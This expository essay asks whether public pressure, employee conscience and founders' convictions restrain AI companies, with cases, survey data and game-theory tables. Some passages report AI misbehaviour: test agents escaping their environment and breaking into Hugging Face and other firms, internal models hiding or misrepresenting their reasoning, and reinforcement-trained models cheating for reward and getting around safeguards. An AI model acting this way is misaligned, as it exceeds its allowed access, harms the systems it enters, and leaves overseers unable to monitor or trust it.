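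A filter is usually cheap compared with a new model, so cost alone doesn't explain why X didn't fully fix the problem. Grok's developer had advertised a "spicy" mode, and a company that sells a product as less restricted than its rivals loses part of its appeal when it adds restrictions. Controversy may even attract customers. Vergnolle links to a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the scandal to raise X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but if controversy can raise a company's value, bad publicity won't always push the company to fix the problem.

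### The boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work at the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Many people suspected that OpenAI had agreed to allow these uses, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged users to leave ChatGPT.

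OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive describing the original deal as "opportunistic and sloppy". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), wording added on 2 March bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data about them. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

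This is the best evidence here that concern for reputation can change a company's behavior without legal pressure. No regulator had asked for the change, and the government was the customer. But OpenAI kept the contract. It maintained that the deal had always contained more safeguards than earlier ones, including Anthropic's, because the models would run only on cloud servers under OpenAI's own safety systems. The Intercept (2026) replied that OpenAI's muddled statements had only raised more questions. The word "intentionally" may also allow surveillance that the department describes as accidental.

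Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the previous day on Saturday, 28 February. The app's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. They were down by only 2% compared with the previous week, though, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip.

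Longer records point to a modest effect on ChatGPT and a larger one on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) measures how often people reach websites through links in each chatbot. ChatGPT's share of these visits fell from 80.0% in February to 76.9% in April, but it had also fallen by 2.1 percentage points in December, before anyone called for a boycott. Claude's share rose from 1.4% in February to 2.9% in March and was still 2.7% in April.

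Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) compares daily users of the seven largest chatbot apps and shows ChatGPT's share falling in March for the fourth month in a row, so some users who left that month might have left even without a boycott. Meanwhile, the whole market was growing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that it later passed a billion.

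OpenAI amended the contract before it could know how many users it would lose for good. It presumably did so because it feared a larger loss, and because of what its staff and leaders thought of the criticism. ChatGPT kept growing through the boycott, according to later figures, which could make the next one less frightening.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) it was testing for hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes details that came out afterwards, including a Reuters report that monitoring had been off during earlier OpenAI tests. Anthropic's agents had reportedly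 entered three other companies' systems.

Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic carried fifty-one signatures from Democrats in the House of Representatives. The signers asked how the agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them, and what Anthropic had changed since. Such letters can embarrass a company but can't force it to answer.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and by November it said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Outsiders can't watch how OpenAI tests its unreleased agents, whereas they can check a facial analysis program by running photographs through it. They also can't tell whether bad publicity, staff alarm at what the agents did, or fear of being sued led to the new requirements. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

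### A public statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

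Anthropic's public position that month was that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The critics were objecting to a strategy that Anthropic pursued openly rather than exposing a hidden fault, and there is no agreed test of whether a company is "safe". The change they wanted could also hurt the company, since a developer that stops while its rivals continue may fall behind. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to care what investors read, but a few weeks is too short a time to judge the statement's effect.

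### Reputation or the law?

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. As Tech Policy Press reported, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

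If OpenAI improves those protections now, it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether it did so to satisfy parents or judges. News of a child's death raises both the expected loss of customers and the expected legal bill. Attorneys general are also more likely to investigate what voters are angry about, so a company may fear bad publicity mainly because it expects lawsuits to follow.

Timing sometimes helps to separate the effects of public pressure from those of legal pressure. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, more than a year before Florida sued, so the state lawsuits cannot have caused that decision, though OpenAI may have expected private claims. Geography can also help, as with Grok, where the block applied only in countries that had outlawed the images. The contract with the Department of War is a clearer case of public pressure, since OpenAI tightened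 terms that its own government had already accepted.

The managers interviewed before 2020 had the same mixture of motives. Almost 70% of those surveyed expected new state laws on data analysis within five years, and some companies adopted ethical standards partly to stay ahead of those laws. The threat of regulation can therefore change a company's conduct before any law exists. If the threat fades, the company loses that reason to keep its standards.

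### How many promises do companies keep?

Companies often respond to public concern with voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the White House they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, report their limits, and take other precautions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

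The average score was 53%.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protects its models well but doesn't describe its methods gets no points for security, and it may have good reasons for keeping quiet. Apple also signed later than the others, so it had less time to publish anything. A score can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

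Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their safety teams adequate resources or authority. Wang and colleagues can't say how much of the good conduct the promises caused, because some companies would have tested their models anyway.

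At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle the most severe risks. By November 2025, eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

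Most companies could have scored much higher without inventing anything, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young industry. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. Many frameworks were also so vague that a reader couldn't tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

### Are ethics statements only publicity?

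Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical statements that improve a company's image while its conduct stays the same. They argue that such statements can do harm, because people will put less pressure on a company they believe is already dealing with a problem, and politicians may see less need for a law. One of the interviewed managers said that talking about responsible data use always helps the brand, and another, who advised companies, described self-regulation as a way to hold off badly written laws.

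The record on the White House commitments gives this charge some support. A company could get good publicity from the 2023 announcement without ever publishing evidence that it had acted on the commitments, because nobody had arranged to check. Research on press releases after legal violations found a similar gap in other industries between how companies presented themselves and what they fixed.

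Defenders of public promises reply that critics can hold companies to them. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had signed a list of promises. OpenAI had said publicly that it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, so critics could compare that promise with the contract, and OpenAI tightened the wording. Employees can also quote a public promise to their managers, which is safer than relying on their own opinion.

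This defence works only for promises that someone can check. "We will publish the results of these tests before each launch" would let any journalist see whether the company had kept its word, whereas "We will advance privacy" commits it to almost nothing. A company can still withdraw a checkable promise, as Anthropic did with its pause and Google did with its pledge on weapons. Critics can then name what the company gave up, but so far neither company appears to have found that criticism too damaging.

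Holding companies to their promises can also discourage them from making any. Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework and still faced a public statement calling it unsafe, partly because it had abandoned a commitment that most of its competitors had never made. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise little. Critics can reduce this effect by also naming the companies that promise nothing.

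### Which problems respond to pressure?

The companies named in Gender Shades had a fault in products that carried their names. Anyone with the photographs could demonstrate the fault, and fixing it made the products better. OpenAI's flattering update was similar, in that users could see the flattery in their own conversations and OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous version.

Pressure has achieved less where one of these conditions was missing. Customers never see how a company guards its model weights, and most companies disclosed almost nothing about it. When false information spreads through many chatbots and websites, no single company clearly caused the damage, so none has much reputation at stake. When the remedy is expensive, companies tend to offer a cheaper one, as OpenAI did when it rewrote a clause but kept the contract.

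Grok is a difficult case because the images were public and Grok had clearly made them. The fix was cheap to build, but it made the product less appealing to customers who had chosen it because it was marketed as having few limits. The cost of a fix therefore has to include the risk of losing those customers.

A few famous cases can't show how often pressure works. Researchers and journalists tend to follow up the scandals that many people remember, and a complaint that a company ignored may leave no record. Some of these companies might have made the same fixes without publicity. Gender Shades is more convincing than the other cases because Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not cover, offer at least a rough comparison.

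Outsiders can sometimes expose a problem that the people it affects can't see. If a facial analysis program misclassified a woman in 2017, she could not have known that it made the same mistake with a third of women who looked like her. Buolamwini and Gebru found the pattern by testing the program on many faces and comparing the error rates between groups. They could do this because the companies sold access to their programs. Outsiders can't run such tests on models that developers keep in-house.

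## How far does personal conscience carry, among staff and among founders?

The people who build an AI system can examine it before outsiders do, so employees who think something is wrong may get it fixed before any customer or journalist notices. They tend to succeed when the repair is cheap and makes the product better. When they object to the product itself, they usually have to choose between giving in and leaving. Founders and chief executives have more power, but they too may not act on their concerns if they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

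### What engineers do when they object

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. They let the engineers decide what counted as an ethical concern. The most common concerns were military uses of their work (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

Engineers had more success when their objections threatened less of the business. One interviewee noticed a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, so the company welcomed the warning, investigated and found a data-entry error. The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.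 Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. He saw no point in saying so, because that would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

Some engineers risked their jobs and got their way. One refused to rush out an update to hospital software because it might harm patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others resisted quietly, including one who deliberately did a bad job on a system for getting past spam filters. Several resigned, and one engineer who turned down work learned that the company "hired someone else".

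*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, 74% of those who answered said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone senior. People with strong concerns were more likely to answer the survey, so it can't show how common such concerns are.

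The developers were answering a hypothetical question, and the sample wasn't random. Some may have pictured a security tool they considered legitimate. People also like to look principled in surveys, so real compliance could be higher than 74%.

Even so, if ten developers work on a feature and each has an independent 26% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 95%. The company can move that person to other work and carry on, so conscience may be more likely to produce witnesses than to stop projects.

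### Employees whose job is ethics

Some companies employ people to find ethical problems in their AI products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current and former members of these ethics teams. Colleagues outside the ethics teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff generally had no authority to change a product before its launch, and the product managers who did were working to a deadline. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were most expensive.

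Companies also judged their teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One intern worked at a company that earned money by keeping people on its platform. To justify slowing the spread of harmful material, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He never saw strong enough evidence of this. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so they lost some influence with each reorganisation.

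One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. A machine-learning researcher in Widder and colleagues' study also relied on a practical argument. He was worried about software that identifies people in photographs, and he persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. This approach works when the ethical choice is also cheaper or better for the product, as it was for the companies that repaired their facial analysis programs. It helps little when the harmful version is more profitable.

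Managers sometimes complained, reasonably, that when ethics staff recommended testing how well a model worked for different groups, often nobody could answer engineers who asked what score they had to reach. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the people under the tightest restrictions are probably missing from the sample.

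*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes ethics staff as low-ranking people trying to change large systems. It argues that one-off efforts can't do this and that companies would have to make ethics reviews a fixed part of development. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted the same thing, along with the authority to require changes before a launch.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

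Like doctors and lawyers, software developers have a professional code, theirs from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading it changes people's decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work. For each story, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

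The students and professionals in the study all imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version of the code. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the 11 stories, among either students or professionals.

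One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general reminder. It was too small to rule out a modest effect, and a code that managers enforce might work better than one that people read once. The 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards answered differently from the rest, and none of them would write the software. They may have followed the news and cared more about such issues already, but a concrete case may also teach people more than a list of principles.

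### Why conscience weakens inside a company

Many people contribute to an AI system, and each may see only a small part of it. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A person who cleans training data may never learn how the finished model responds to a user in distress. Someone who sees a problem can reasonably assume that another team is responsible for it.

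*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with ethical principles and ways of reducing risk varied by role and region. Two people on the same project may therefore disagree about whether there is a problem to report.

Staff who recognise a problem usually can't stop a release. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% said that the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. If that is right, a company whose chief executive is untroubled by a problem will often carry on as usual, even if hundreds of its engineers are troubled by it.

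High pay makes it harder to refuse work on ethical grounds. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, said that developers can earn six figures out of college and sometimes seven later. He thought most would overlook a lot for that money. AI companies often pay partly in shares, which employees earn gradually by staying. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $1 million and will receive another $1 million if she stays two more years. If she resigns now, she loses the second million. If she stays and issues a public warning that cuts the company's value by 5%, she loses $50,000 on the shares she already owns and may lose her job too.

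Money can also free people to act. Some of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study found it easier to object because they had savings, an inheritance or no family to support. Engineers on employer-sponsored visas were in a much weaker position, because losing their job could force them to leave the country soon after. A researcher who has already sold valuable shares may likewise be freer to object than a newcomer who has rent to pay.

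The people who join and stay at a company also differ in their moral views from those who don't. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build very powerful AI is unlikely to apply to a frontier company, and someone who comes to think so after joining is likely to leave. Miklian and Hoelscher found that more than half of the developers at social media and advertising companies would build the freedom-restricting feature without significant objection, a higher share than elsewhere. Such companies may attract people who mind less, or people may get used to the work.

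Employees may believe that refusing would change nothing because someone else would do the job. They are sometimes right, but a replacement may take months to find and may be less skilled. One contractor whom Widder and colleagues interviewed heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned. If 50 people each stay because one departure would make no difference, together they may sustain a project that could not continue without them. Frontier AI companies depend on scarce specialists, so the argument that anyone can be replaced is weaker there than in most workplaces.

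### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a person who is unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). An employee who leaves deprives the organisation of their labour but also of an internal critic, while management can ignore an employee who stays and objects. Employees have more influence if management believes they might leave. Loyalty can make people stay and argue for longer, but if the people who care most leave first, those who remain will resist less.

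Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his shares. As he left, he warned in a post on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who kept their jobs, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. The proposals included a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special committee on AI, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some Republicans joined in, including Senator Ted Cruz, who said he was working on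 a bill about catastrophic risks.

Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually hurt the credibility of the people who make them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence. Reason described the bill in November, but it has not become law.

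New York City's council moved faster, calling a hearing for 5 October at which Coxon agreed to testify. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned they could face subpoenas. The council was considering bills that would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, require outside checks of some systems, and give whistleblowers a share of fines.

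Coxon's sacrifice made it hard to accuse him of seeking profit, and his colleagues' support made it hard to dismiss him as a lone eccentric, but neither proves that his forecast is correct. He was objecting to the race that Anthropic and OpenAI were in, not exposing a secret fault at Anthropic, and neither company could end that race by fixing a product.

### Protests at Google and OpenAI

When many employees object together, management can't easily replace them all. In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. In April, The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter demanding that Google leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned, according to Gizmodo. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons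 and for surveillance that violates international norms.

The protesters had several advantages. Google needed its engineers, newspapers were covering the dispute, and the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, while the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. But Google executives had hoped for much more military business, so the protest probably cost the company more than $9 million. The project continued with other contractors.

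Time reported that nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts, and that some of them later complained that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together, including on national security.

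A reader who shares that view may find the change of mind reasonable in a more dangerous world. But the case also shows how much a concession to staff depends on their continued pressure.

OpenAI employees used the threat of a mass departure even more effectively, though for a different purpose. In November 2023, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees trusted Altman and thought the board had acted recklessly. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Staff who act together can overrule the people in charge, but not necessarily for the sake of caution.

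Collective action is also rare among ordinary engineers. Only one of the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed brought up unions, and he had tried to organise one by himself.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Employees told Mills in November 2026 that they doubted whether their companies' strongest models could be released safely, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution. Others wanted their companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

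Their main worry was that people were losing the ability to check what the models do. Developers have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both companies said they might slow down for safety, and Anthropic added that it had already delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security.

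Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some of them outside the two companies. That is enough to establish that there was a real argument, but not what share of the staff agreed, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, their doubts show that the mechanisms described above don't silence everyone, even at companies whose employees have a lot of money at stake.

Employees of frontier companies have also called collectively for preparations to slow AI development if necessary, in a letter that Mowshowitz discusses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. It is easier to agree on preparations than on an immediate halt, and a company can accept the request without yet giving anything up.

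### Why two worried companies may both race

The people who run a company can order a delay, but they also have to consider their rivals. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 20. If they move at the same speed, each gets 10. If one slows down alone, it gets 4 and its rival gets 16. Each company that races also adds a danger that both companies' leaders consider as bad as a loss of 5.

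| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −1, B: 11 |
| **A races** | A: 11, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B slows down, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 0, although each would get 10 if both slowed down.

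Stronger convictions would change the result. A company gains 6 in market value by racing, whether or not its rival races. If its leaders thought the danger they add by racing was worse than losing 6, they would slow down even if the rival kept racing.

This assumes that slowing down removes a company's share of the danger. Leaders may instead believe that their rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. Suppose one racing company creates a danger equivalent to a loss of 9, and a second adds only 1.

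| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −5, B: 7 |
| **A races** | A: 7, B: −5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, since 10 is better than 7, but prefers to race if B races, since 0 is better than −5. Neither would want to break an agreement to slow down if each could check that the other was keeping it, but if neither can check, both may race out of mistrust.

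The remedy therefore depends on what the leaders believe about the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies have a reason to cheat, so they need someone who can punish cheating. In the game where one company racing is dangerous enough by itself, they mainly need a reliable way to watch each other. Real companies make such choices repeatedly, so each can respond if the other breaks its word. But there are more than two companies, in several countries, which makes it harder to watch them and punish cheating.

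### What leaders have promised

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. According to Time, the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic was ahead in the race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

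Kaplan's reasoning fits the second table. If a rival will create nearly all of the danger anyway, a company that pauses alone falls behind and makes people hardly any safer. A report summarised by Fudan University reaches the same conclusion and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with checks that all of them have stopped.

But a company that cared only about market share would say the same thing, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did. A promise to slow down only when ahead offers no protection in a close race, when companies are under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Defenders of the change can reply that a promise the company expected to break would have been worth even less.

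OpenAI's leaders have also made their restraint depend on other companies. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

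An agreement of this kind needs a measure of ability that all the companies trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower scores are better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

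Kaplan expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. According to Mills's article, models trained this way can get better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting around safeguards. A badly chosen limit could therefore lead companies that complied to build more dangerous systems.

The leaders of both companies now say they want to slow down if others do. That is progress towards an agreement in the situation the second table describes, where each company mainly needs to be sure that the other will slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a company benefits from persuading its rival to slow down while it secretly carries on, so public support for limits proves little until outsiders can check that both companies are keeping to them.

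### Is a careful company better inside the race or outside it?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor partly because they were worried about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues that if careful people refuse to build powerful AI, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian governments build it first. He also argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can prove that safety pays, and its competitors then have to match it. He calls this a "race to the top".

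A company at the frontier can also study the strongest models directly, employ researchers who want to make them safer, and speak to lawmakers as someone who would be bound by the rules it proposes. There is some evidence that competitors copy good practice. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for such frameworks at the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

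The main objection is that a careful company still adds a competitor to the race, gives investors another place to put their money, and pushes rivals to move faster when it succeeds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. The organisers of the public statement against Anthropic made a similar complaint.

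Founders also have a personal reason to believe the argument for taking part, since it lets them follow their conscience and become very rich. This is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert rather than argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

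The disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would have moved just as fast, Anthropic's safety work is nearly all gain. If Anthropic sped everyone up, that work has to make up for the preparation time the world lost. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so informed people will probably keep disagreeing.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

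On the day OpenAI's leaders made their proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he denied any specific incident had caused the delay and said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend and acts on human values.

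Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Specialists are scarce, so reassigning them is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a statement.

This is evidence against the simplest reading of the payoff tables, because Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI to slow down too. But a six-week delay may not hurt it much. According to Mills, Anthropic already had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones it was selling, so starting late on the next one would not leave it without a product.

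Investors didn't seem to mind either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public earlier that month, and Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption, which the company had not confirmed. If investors rewarded the delay, the company's interests and its leaders' convictions both favoured it, and we can't tell from the episode which mattered more.

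Critics of the plan mostly thought it was too small. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. Over six generations of models, 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

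*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume it slowly if the talks fail.

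Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. No outsider can enforce that promise. The company also said it might extend the six-week delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A long extension while competitors kept training would hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks, and would be better evidence that its leaders' consciences can outweigh the pressure to keep up.

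## Why do so few insiders blow the whistle?

If an AI company breaks a promise that outsiders can't check, its employees will probably know first. Other industries already depend on insiders to uncover misconduct. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025 in which people defrauded their own employers, as described by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audits.

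These figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered. In the frauds they include, the employer was the victim, so it usually had good reason to welcome a tip. Someone who objects to a product that earns their employer money can't count on the same welcome.

### What people expect to do and what they do

Most people think they would report serious misconduct. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested this in an experiment at VU University Amsterdam, published in 2012. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a study in Rome. Six people had spent time completely isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to avoid spoiling their data.

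The experimenter said he wanted to repeat the study with students. He asked each participant to write a message persuading fellow students to take part, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers. He then left the participant alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox. The participants believed this story, which was false.

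The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | Students who predicted they would do this | Students who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had also written the message, obeying the experimenter but objecting in secret. Personality tests found no significant differences between students who reported, those who refused and those who obeyed, but a group of 14 is too small to reveal a modest difference.

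The students had no jobs to lose and could report anonymously, so fear for their careers can't explain why so few of them reported. But they had only about ten minutes to decide, whereas an employee may have months to gather evidence and ask for advice.

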